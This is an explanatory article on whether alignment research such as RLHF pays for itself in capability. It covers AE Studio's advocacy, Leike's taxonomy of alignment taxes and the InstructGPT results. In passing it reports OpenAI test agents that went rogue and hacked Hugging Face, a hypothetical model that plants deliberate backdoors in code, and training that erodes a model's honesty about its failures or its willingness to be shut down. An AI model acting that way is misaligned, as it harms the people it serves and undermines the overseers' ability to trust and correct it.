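# Claims that alignment research pays for itself in capability

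## What does it mean to say that alignment research pays for itself?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that research on making AI systems do what people intend also makes those systems more capable, by enough to make up for the time and money spent on it. The argument matters because public debate usually treats safety as a drawback. For example, longer testing delays a model's release, and a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones. If the argument is right, a company that cares only about profit still has a reason to do alignment research, and a government that wants fast progress has no reason to object.

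The advocates' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that many people credit with making ChatGPT useful. They call the general idea a "negative alignment tax". In September 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published a post titled *The case for a negative alignment tax*.

### Alignment, capability and usefulness

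Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, defined it more narrowly in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that an aligned AI is trying to do what you want it to do. A system that is aligned in this sense can still fail through incompetence, by misreading an instruction or lacking the skill to carry it out. People who worry about catastrophe from AI usually ask whether a future system would still be trying to do what people want once it was far more capable than humans and nobody could check its work.

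OpenAI's researchers needed a definition of alignment that they could measure in a product. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) counted a language model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They couldn't compare the model's statements with its beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true instead of whether the model was honest. They measured helpfulness mainly by asking paid labelers which answers they preferred. Much of what this literature reports as better alignment is therefore an increase in how much people like the answers.

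Capability is what a system can do at its best, and researchers usually measure it by scores on tasks. Usefulness is what users get from the system in practice, which also depends on whether it applies that capability to what they ask. A highly capable system can therefore be of little use. A commenter on AE Studio's post imagined a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, that mostly didn't work but showed great competence when a user found the right prompt. It might sometimes write professional-looking code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while its aligned counterpart reliably wrote beginner's code without one. The commenter wrote that this is what an alignment tax would look like. The aligned model in this example is less capable, but many customers would still be better off with it.

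Some writers count alignment as a capability. The essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, for example, states that "Safety and alignment are AI capabilities". By that definition, every advance in alignment is an advance in capability, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim is worth testing only if capability means something that a model could gain or lose separately from how well it follows people's intentions.

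### How RLHF works

A base model continues text, which can be a problem when a user wants it to follow an instruction. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example, reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, responded with more requests of the same sort, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and going on to relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a plausible continuation, since a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises. But Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

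Fortune (2022) pointed out that access to GPT-3 and its relatives was also OpenAI's only commercial product. When a customer asked for an explanation and got a list of exercises, that was an alignment problem, and it also made the product hard to use. One remedy fixed both, and advocates of the negative tax generalise from this case.

RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, has three steps. In the first, a labeler writes a good answer to the moon-landing request, a few simple sentences about people who flew to the moon. The developers collect such answers for about 13,000 prompts and train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model tends to answer the request, whereas the base model would have extended the list.

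Next, the developers have the model produce several answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them. Suppose one answer tells the story in simple words, another defines the moon as a natural satellite, and another drifts off into gravity. The labeler ranks them in that order. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 separate comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with the comparisons. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

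loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the labeler preferred, y₂ the other answer, r the score, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. If the simple story scores two points above the definition, the reward model in effect predicts that a labeler will prefer the story with a probability of 88%. Only the differences between scores carry meaning.

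The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them with no human present, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is that the reward model only approximates the labelers' taste. If training pushes hard enough, the model will arrive at answers that score well and that no labeler would like. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, and what they maximise is

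r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. The penalty is 2.3β for an answer that has become ten times as likely and zero for one whose probability has not changed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method's objective in the same two parts, a stand-in reward for human preferences and a restraint on distance from the starting model. After all three steps, the response to the moon-landing request began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT, and its labelers much preferred them to GPT-3.

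Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. The people who instruct the labelers decide what the model learns to do. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general. Another commenter on AE Studio's post observed that RLHF would work just as well for training a spambot, with raters scoring each message by how human it looked and how much it made them want to buy.

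### Where the "alignment tax" came from

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been thinking mainly of extra time. Yudkowsky's working assumption in 2017 was that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every possible corner, even if both had the same ideas and computing power. He argued by analogy with other engineering, such as building space probes, which engineers check far more than things they could fix later because nobody can repair a probe after launch.

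Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can pay it, either because someone has persuaded them to or because an agreement binds their competitors as well. Or researchers can reduce it, either by making easily aligned kinds of AI competitive or by finding ways to align the kinds that already are. RLHF takes the latter approach. A diagram in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post in which Christiano shared the talk, shows "alignment" and "competence" as separate parts of making AI go well, and the researcher Rohin Shah noted below the post that the tax applies only to alignment. On this view, making AI competent is a different job, and alignment research does well if it takes away little competence.

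AE Studio quotes a wiki entry that defines the two extremes of the alignment tax. With "no tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "max tax", aligning a system removes all of its performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

Ouyang and colleagues used "tax" more narrowly, to mean the performance a model loses on standard tests when developers train it with RLHF. They worried that if alignment makes a model worse at tasks people care about, people have an incentive to use the unaligned version and might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

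Leike distinguished three costs of alignment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the cost of the alignment work in researchers' time, computing and payments to labelers. He roughly guessed that this tax was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT. A time-to-deployment tax is delay, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time he wrote.

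He also proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it needs two attempts at every task, with someone keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. He thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

Leike's division gives "pays for itself" a fairly exact meaning. Aligning a model always takes some money and time, and it pays for itself if the aligned model outperforms the alternative by enough to outweigh both.

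### Negative compared with what?

An alignment tax is negative when the aligned system is more capable or cheaper than its unaligned counterpart. AE Studio's post presents this as better than "no tax" because even developers who don't care about safety would then adopt the aligned system for its performance. Leike had already used the phrase "negative performance tax" for cases where alignment training raises a model's test scores.

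A claim that alignment research pays for itself needs a comparison model, the unaligned alternative against which the alignment tax is measured. In an invented example, a base model scores 40 for usefulness, a model trained only to be helpful scores 75, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 72 because it sometimes refuses innocent requests. The tax on the helpful and harmless model is the comparison model's score minus 72.

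| Comparison model | Its usefulness (invented) | Tax on the helpful and harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 40 − 72 = −32 |
| Model trained only to be helpful | 75 | 75 − 72 = +3 |

The same product has a large negative tax when compared with the model at 40 and a small positive tax when compared with the model at 75. Much of the argument under AE Studio's post comes from using these different baselines. A commenter doubted that RLHF would lose any capability if the raters were told to reward help and ignore harm, and thought it would probably gain some. AE Studio replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, which goes well beyond whether the model will use rude words. Both sides can be right, because the commenter was comparing with the model at 75 and AE Studio with the model at 40.

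The relevant comparison is with whatever people would use if the aligned model did not exist. In 2020, a customer of OpenAI would have used a base model. A company that sells an assistant now competes with rivals who also train for helpfulness, so it could lose customers to the model at 75. Leike judged the tax on usability to be strongly negative compared with base models, since "they aren't trying to help you", but he added that restrictions on content might impose a positive tax. As an example, he said that OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards, and that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer, became more widely used. He warned that the products also differed in other ways.

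The table measures usefulness, but the advocates' claim is often about capability. A skilled user might be able to get the base model to do everything the other two can. In that case, alignment training has made the capability easier to reach without adding to it, and the tax would be −32 in usefulness but zero in capability.

### Three quantities under one name

In reply to AE Studio, a commenter on the forum LessWrong separated three things that people call the alignment tax. Two of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution:

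- the gap between nearest designs: how much harder it is to build the safe transformative AI that is technologically closest than the dangerous one that is closest;
- the expected premium for safety: how much harder transformative AI is likely to be to build if it has to be safe, compared with the transformative AI that people are likely to build when nobody imposes that condition;
- the average drain: how much the effort spent on alignment takes away from the capability or usefulness of AI in general.

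The commenter argued that the average drain can be negative while the other two quantities stay positive, and that calling such a situation optimistic was "way too hasty."

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four equally likely ways to build transformative AI. Two are dangerous and would take 1,000 and 1,200 researcher-years, and two are safe and would take 1,400 and 1,800. The easiest safe design takes 400 more researcher-years than the easiest dangerous one. The four designs average 1,350 researcher-years and the two safe ones average 1,600, so the expected extra work for safety is 250 researcher-years.

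Now alignment researchers spend 100 researcher-years on a technique that, like RLHF, helps with almost any model, and it reduces the work needed for every design by 150 researcher-years. The average drain is −50, so the research has more than paid for itself. But dangerous AI is also closer than it was, because the nearest dangerous design now takes only 850 researcher-years. The nearest safe design takes 1,250, so the gap is still 400, and the premium is still 250.

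Critics call this capability spillover, meaning capability progress that results from safety research. A technique can change the other two quantities only if it favours the safe designs. If it took 500 off each safe design and didn't change the dangerous ones, the nearest safe design would take 900, 100 less than the nearest dangerous one, and the expected premium would fall to zero.

AE Studio largely accepted the distinction. It replied that it did not celebrate every capability gain from alignment work, but meant techniques that by their nature improve both alignment and capability, so that a developer who wanted the most capable AI would choose them over other routes to the same capability. The post itself calls safetywashing, the practice of presenting work that mainly advances capability as progress in safety, a real and continuing concern. It is harder to tell whether RLHF favours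 safe designs in the way the reply requires than whether it makes products better, and the spambot is a reason to doubt that it favours them.

### Weak, middle and strong versions of the claim

People who say that alignment research pays for itself may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The weak version of the claim is that some alignment techniques raise capability. One good example establishes it, provided that the speaker names the comparison model and measures capability as well as usefulness. This version can be true even if there is a substantial alignment tax. One of AE Studio's commenters noted that if 90% of alignment methods raised capability cost-effectively and 10% did not, there would still be a tax, because someone would still have to pay for the 10%.

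The middle version of the claim is that alignment research as a whole repays its cost. Judging this means adding up the failures along with the successes and deciding whose costs to count. Leike thought one could regard the work of the entire alignment research community as a development tax on future, more general AI, though not on today's products. The answer also depends on what else the money could have bought. The same commenter argued that if a company knows a cheaper way to raise capability, money spent on alignment is a positive tax even when it brings some capability.

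AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to get certain capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar case for RLHF. Fine-tuning their largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and they concluded that spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training a larger model, at least for their customers' tasks. This is a good argument about one technique at one time, but it does not cover alignment research that is never used in a product.

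The strong version is that the techniques needed to align very powerful AI will also make it more capable. AE Studio's "best imaginable case" is a technique that is guaranteed to remove the risk of existential catastrophe and that improves capability so clearly that anyone trying to build human-level AI has to adopt it. In the same post, AE Studio calls the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic" and expects that RLHF will probably not scale that far.

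One commenter thought the strong version was probably provably false in the limit, because an agent that pursues goal A will achieve less of A if it must also serve goal B. AE Studio's response was to build other people's goals into the agent's own from the start. This removes the conflict inside the agent, and AE Studio suspects that many social skills depend on such a foundation. But a developer who wants only A, and doesn't care what happens to everyone else, would still get more of A from an agent without the extra goals.

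RLHF is weak evidence for the strong version. The method relies on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is easy when the task is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Leike expected that developers would need other techniques, with AI helping to judge the answers, once models took on tasks that humans struggle to evaluate. Ouyang and colleagues listed as a disadvantage that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

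## Who makes this argument, and what do they ask for?

Leaders of AI companies often say that safety work is good for their products. AE Studio goes further and uses the companies' experience with RLHF to argue for more effort and money for alignment, first from researchers and later from the US government.

### What company leaders say

InstructGPT was the argument's first commercial example. When OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, it said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. Its labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. By that measure, alignment training improved the product more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune the same day that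 OpenAI had announced significant progress on getting AI to do what humans want (*OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*).

OpenAI was more careful about capability. It suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. It also admitted that the training made its models worse at some academic language tests. Mixing in a little of GPT-3's original training data reduced this decline, and the resulting models beat GPT-3 on several tests.

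Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which describes how the company meant to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately, because progress on both often has to come together. His reason was that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That reason concerns how capability helps safety, so a company could accept it and still expect its safety work to cost a great deal.

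Altman also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, but some research with a negative alignment tax, meaning it improves both safety and capability, would lower it. Suppose, in invented units, that safety normally advances by 2 a year and capability by 10, a ratio of 0.2. A technique that adds 1 to each raises the ratio to 3/11, or about 0.27, while one that adds 1 to safety and 10 to capability lowers it to 3/20, or 0.15.

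Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents safety most openly as a selling point. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2020 with six other former OpenAI employees, partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), Amodei says the company soon found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, since "Businesses value trust and reliability". Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operation in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Nick Johnston of Salesforce, a business-software company, said clients in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure.

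These are mostly claims about trust, which can bring in customers without making a model more capable. Kahn also attributes Anthropic's sales to Claude doing better than its rivals at work such as writing code. The design-software company Figma chose Claude for one of its products because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". To credit alignment research with that sale, one would have to show that the research had improved the code.

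In 2026 both chief executives described safety as a burden or a limit. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as telling the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and made it "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". His remark is compatible with synergies, because some safety work can attract customers even if safety work as a whole costs more than it brings in. It counts a little against the middle version of the claim, that alignment research as a whole repays its cost. But "safety stuff" includes much more than alignment, such as filters against misuse, and a company with a reputation for safety may gain from seeming to make sacrifices for it.

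Altman spoke to Axios (2026) after a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, went rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said he suspected that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". If he is right, every month that alignment research takes off the wait brings a more capable model to market a month sooner. In Leike's terms, the research reduces the time-to-deployment tax. Only a company willing to wait can save this time, because one that would have released the model anyway has no delay to shorten.

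Leike, now at Anthropic, has recently written more about how capability helps alignment. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reported that Claude was writing almost all of the code for alignment research there. In an informal poll, managers of that research said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. He also remarked that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude "that's just as smart and agentic". If so, a developer could remove a current model's alignment and keep its capability, though alignment research may still have helped to build that capability.

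### AE Studio's case to researchers

AE Studio wrote its first essay on the subject, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, for people who already worked on alignment. AE Studio had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% of them disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capability, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals were mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than the survey found. AE Studio concluded that the field had neglected the relationship between alignment and capability, and warned that taboos on capability work could backfire.

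The survey is better evidence that researchers tolerate capability spillover than that they believe in a negative alignment tax. A researcher can accept that risk and still expect safe AI to be at a disadvantage to unsafe AI.

In the essay, AE Studio assumes that companies will keep building more capable AI because there are trillions of dollars in it. Its main argument is that this incentive works against any safety technique that reduces performance. It therefore asked researchers and founders of alignment start-ups to look for neglected techniques that improve both safety and performance.

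Besides RLHF, AE Studio's examples in *The case for a negative alignment tax* included process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. AE Studio called OpenAI's o1 models the strongest evidence to date that this improves both capability and alignment. It pointed to a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it used process supervision for o1, so nobody outside the company could credit the method with either improvement.

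AE Studio also said that it would be unwise to press ahead with capability work before robust techniques of this sort existed. It added that even with such a technique, developers would still have to choose between a little more performance and a little more alignment.

Others have made a similar case to capability researchers. An undated post on a website for MIT alumni, *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, encourages them to consider alignment because it is underexplored, can help get products launched and can improve capability, with RLHF as the "most prominent example". The post then lists open questions that might interest both capability and alignment researchers, from how to make models more factual to how humans could supervise AI that surpasses them. Answering some of these questions would not obviously advance both safety and capability. Learning how a model stores facts, for example,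 could interest both groups without making the model safer or more capable.

### From researchers to Washington

Around the time Donald Trump returned to office, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, made the argument in *How Trump can make AI safe*, published by the Las Vegas Review-Journal. He called for a Manhattan Project for alignment, with "massively increased funding for neglected, moonshot approaches". Jacob Helberg, a prominent member of a congressional commission on competition with China, had already proposed a Manhattan Project to win the AI race. Rosenblatt agreed about the urgency and wanted the project to cover alignment as well as capability.

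He made the capability argument in one clause, writing that the evidence "increasingly suggests" that the best alignment research enhances capability by making systems safer and more reliable, but he didn't name any of this evidence. Most of the article appeals to national interest. He argued that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as Chinese-built AI would. In February 2025 he also discussed AI competition on the podcast of City Journal (2025), a conservative policy magazine.

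At a summit in Paris that month, Vice President JD Vance moved the discussion from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity", and David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, praised the change. AE Studio had found that officials in Washington were starting to take advanced AI seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and Trump announced a $500 billion data-centre project called Stargate. It had also found that many officials were wary of safety measures that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

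AE Studio responded on 22 February 2025 with *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, its fullest statement of the argument for governments. The reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly all the major developers use RLHF or a variant in which AI gives the feedback. They do so because competition requires it, and not necessarily because they care about alignment.
2. RLHF came from alignment research, so at least one alignment technique has paid for itself.
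3. Other alignment techniques, including some that hardly anyone funds, may do the same.
4. Companies will adopt such techniques without compulsion, which will make AI safer.

Therefore governments should help to pay for the search.

The first two premises depend partly on how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explains. Even if RLHF explains most of it, the third premise generalises from a technique that people remember because it succeeded. AE Studio offers ten recent papers as further examples, though people could dispute whether they concern safety or only better performance. It acknowledges that not every technique will have a negative tax and that most unconventional ideas will probably fail.

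The conclusion can hold even if most projects fail. Suppose that each neglected project has a 2% chance of producing an important alignment technique, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only half of the successful techniques also improve capability, each project has a 1% chance of producing one that does both, and the chance of at least one such technique is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the odds, since projects that rely on the same mistaken assumption will fail together. But a government could reasonably fund the projects at those odds if it cared about alignment and not only about capability.

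The fourth premise is harder to defend. Companies will adopt whatever improves their products, but this makes AI safer only if the same changes also improve safety. A commenter on the essay objected that AE Studio assumed developers using current methods would not build unaligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon enough to matter. The reply was that there might or might not be time, but trying was worthwhile. In a footnote, AE Studio called methods like those in the ten papers "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligence, and noted that greater capability can give models more ways to get around human oversight.

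### What AE Studio asks the government to do

AE Studio presents its proposals as an alternative both to heavy regulation or pauses and to unrestrained acceleration. It asks for:

- computing credits, grants or preferential government contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods, or that publish evidence of systematically testing new ones, with no penalty for other companies;
- programmes in the style of DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, to test neglected approaches at scale and share partial results openly;
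- a rapid expansion in the use of AI agents to do alignment research, which it considers worth paying for even if only about 1% of their output is of any use;
- a requirement that computing centres on federal land, or built with federal money, set aside a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D".

Only the requirement for computing centres would force anyone to do anything, and companies could avoid it by building elsewhere with their own money.

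AE Studio argues that alignment research needs a subsidy even if it pays for itself, because early investment brings costs down and mainstream funders ignore risky ideas. There is also a standard economic reason for a subsidy. When rivals can copy a discovery, as they copied RLHF, the company that paid for it can't keep all of the benefit, so companies will spend less on such research than it is worth to everyone combined.

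That reasoning supports open research programmes better than it supports rewards for adoption. AE Studio itself says that nearly every major developer already uses RLHF because it has to. If RLHF counted as one of the best methods, the government would be paying companies for something they already do. Paying them to publish tests of new techniques would be more likely to produce research that would not otherwise happen.

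Another commenter on the essay worried that companies could get the subsidies by passing off capability work as safety work, and asked whether the government could tell the difference. The phrase "capability-friendly" makes the difference harder to tell, because a project that improves a model's scores would meet half the description even if it did nothing for alignment. Research on how to shut a model down safely might have trouble qualifying, because it may never improve a product.

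### Solar panels and fighter jets

The essay's title refers to an analogy with renewable energy. For decades people dismissed solar power as an expensive luxury. Then research, public support and mass production brought its cost down from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and solar now undercuts fossil fuels in many regions. AE Studio gives the example of Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city. It switched to renewable energy in 2015 after comparing long-term costs, which benefited the climate whether or not residents cared about it.

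The history of solar power is good evidence that a worthwhile technology can need public money, but it is a weaker guide to whether profitable alignment techniques will make AI safe. A solar panel bought for its cheap electricity still benefits the environment. However, a company that adopts RLHF to increase sales can choose what the raters reward and leave out whatever makes the model safer but harder to sell.

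Three days later AE Studio published the essay again on its own website, with fighter jets in place of the solar panels. The new version was by Rosenblatt (2025), under the title *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Most of the text stayed the same, including the ten papers and most of the policy requests, but he made these changes:

| | 22 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
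|---|---|---|
| Main analogy | Solar and wind power | The F-16 fighter |
| Example of falling costs | Solar panels | Precision-guided weapons |
| Model for government incentives | Guaranteed prices for solar power | Defence contracts that reward cybersecurity |
| Conservatives | "them" | "us conservatives" |
| RLHF, where the essay first mentions it | A "clearly imperfect" alignment technique | An alignment technique |
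| Warning that such methods are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligence | In a footnote | Missing |

Judging by the changes, AE Studio wrote the first version for people already worried about AI catastrophe and the second for conservatives interested in defence. Choosing an example to suit the audience is ordinary advocacy, but leaving out the warning matters more, because a policymaker who read only the second version would not learn that AE Studio thought such methods would probably fail on the most dangerous systems. Rosenblatt did keep a footnote mentioning RLHF's "serious shortcomings as an alignment technique".

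The F-16 is also the weaker analogy. A group known as the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile aircraft when military leaders preferred heavier and more heavily armed ones, and the F-16 went on to outperform its heavier counterparts in combat. But the Fighter Mafia wanted a light aircraft because they thought it would win, so their success is little evidence about whether a constraint adopted for safety will also improve performance.

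### AE Studio in 2026

AE Studio stands to gain from the policies it recommends. It wants public money for neglected approaches to alignment, and it describes its own research as neglected. In both versions of the 2025 essay, it mentioned its system for testing such ideas and said that expanding that system would need more government and industry support.

By late 2026 AE Studio was also advertising its alignment research to government and national-security customers. Three government procurement marketplaces, including DARPA's, had classed its work as "Awardable". It described its team as independent and grant-funded, and said it made its case to senior officials in Congress, the White House and defence agencies, and in the Wall Street Journal. AE Studio's stake in the argument is a good reason to want evidence from people with less to gain, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

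The company now makes a further argument for alignment that improves capability. It expects future models to keep learning after their release, and says that the alignment that survives will be "the kind that also makes the model more capable". Suppose a developer keeps training a model to complete more tasks. The training will tend to remove the model's honesty about its failures if admitting them lowers its score, but preserve that honesty if it helps the model find its mistakes and complete more tasks.

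This is a reason to want such alignment, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. It also suggests a limit, because this kind of training would preserve honesty only where honesty raised the score, and a willingness to be shut down might never raise it.

AE Studio has also become more critical of RLHF. In 2024 it thought the method probably wouldn't scale to much more powerful AI. It now groups RLHF with methods that shape how models behave but "don't align the model underneath". RLHF can still be an example of alignment research that made money, but the fourth premise also requires profit to bring alignment with it. If AE Studio is right about RLHF's limits, companies adopted the method for profit without getting a model that was aligned underneath.

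## Did RLHF make ChatGPT useful?

In its case for public funding, AE Studio assumes that RLHF came from alignment research and turned language models into something people would pay for. The history supports the claim about RLHF's origin, but its effect is harder to judge because OpenAI changed several other things between GPT-3, which it sold to software developers, and ChatGPT, which tens of millions of people were using within a few months.

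### The safety motive

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the AI does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and that a simple attempt will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. They connected this difficulty to then-recent worries about misaligned AI. Apart from safety, they argued that reinforcement learning would be useful for many more tasks if people could teach goals that are hard to specify.

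The researchers replaced the formula with a person, who watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the AI trained against that model. The person had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did. With at most five hours of human time, the method could teach the AI most of a set of Atari video games and simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. On some tasks, the AI did better when it trained on human feedback than when it trained on the task's real score.

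Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, wrote that he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 partly to get other machine-learning researchers interested in fixing its problems. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it on people's evaluations of its actions. But he expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a powerful AI might turn on its overseers too quickly for anyone to correct it. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had no interest in these problems because they thought even the basic version would need too much human labour.

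Alignment researchers developed RLHF for safety reasons, but they built on earlier work. Christiano and colleagues cited most of a decade of research on learning from human ratings and described their contribution as scaling it up to deep learning.

### What the InstructGPT experiment measured

The best evidence on what RLHF did for language models comes from the InstructGPT experiment. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test that included spotting sensitive or harmful text. When comparing model outputs, the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

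These labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with worked examples, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find. The labelers also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version of GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues checked several of the test's obvious weaknesses. The prompts came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The remaining problem was that the labelers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted.

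Only the comparison with the supervised model isolates the effect of RLHF, and it is not quite fair. The supervised model learned only from about 13,000 demonstrations, while the RLHF model also learned from labelers' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The supervised model might have come closer to the RLHF model if it had been given as much human work.

Fine-tuning took far less compute than training GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% as much as training GPT-3, and the full RLHF model took 60, or 1.6%.

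### What it did to test scores

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 by most of the measures used. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. But on several standard tests of language ability, RLHF made the model worse. These are some of the scores for models with 175 billion parameters, each of which saw a few solved examples before answering:

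| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with original training data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about details in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

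RLHF alone lowered the model's translation score by a third and its SQuAD score by a quarter. To reduce these drops, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data during reinforcement learning, using eight passages for every answer it wrote. They also tried strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. On their smallest model, even a hundred times the usual penalty did not restore the scores, and it lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers.

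Mixing in the old data removed most of the tax, and OpenAI included this step in the model it called InstructGPT. Some losses remained. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. The experiment therefore found a large gain in usefulness, while capability scores rose on some tests, fell on others and stayed about the same on a few.

Kahn was not surprised that customers preferred InstructGPT despite its lower scores, because most businesses care more about trustworthiness once performance is good enough. Ouyang and colleagues also explained the gap between preference and scores by noting that the standard tests barely cover open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of what customers asked for. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18%.

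### Helpful first, harmless later

The instructions to labelers bear on whether InstructGPT counts as a success for safety. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but for the final evaluation told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more for most tasks. The researchers explained that teaching a model to refuse requests involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later, and that the model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

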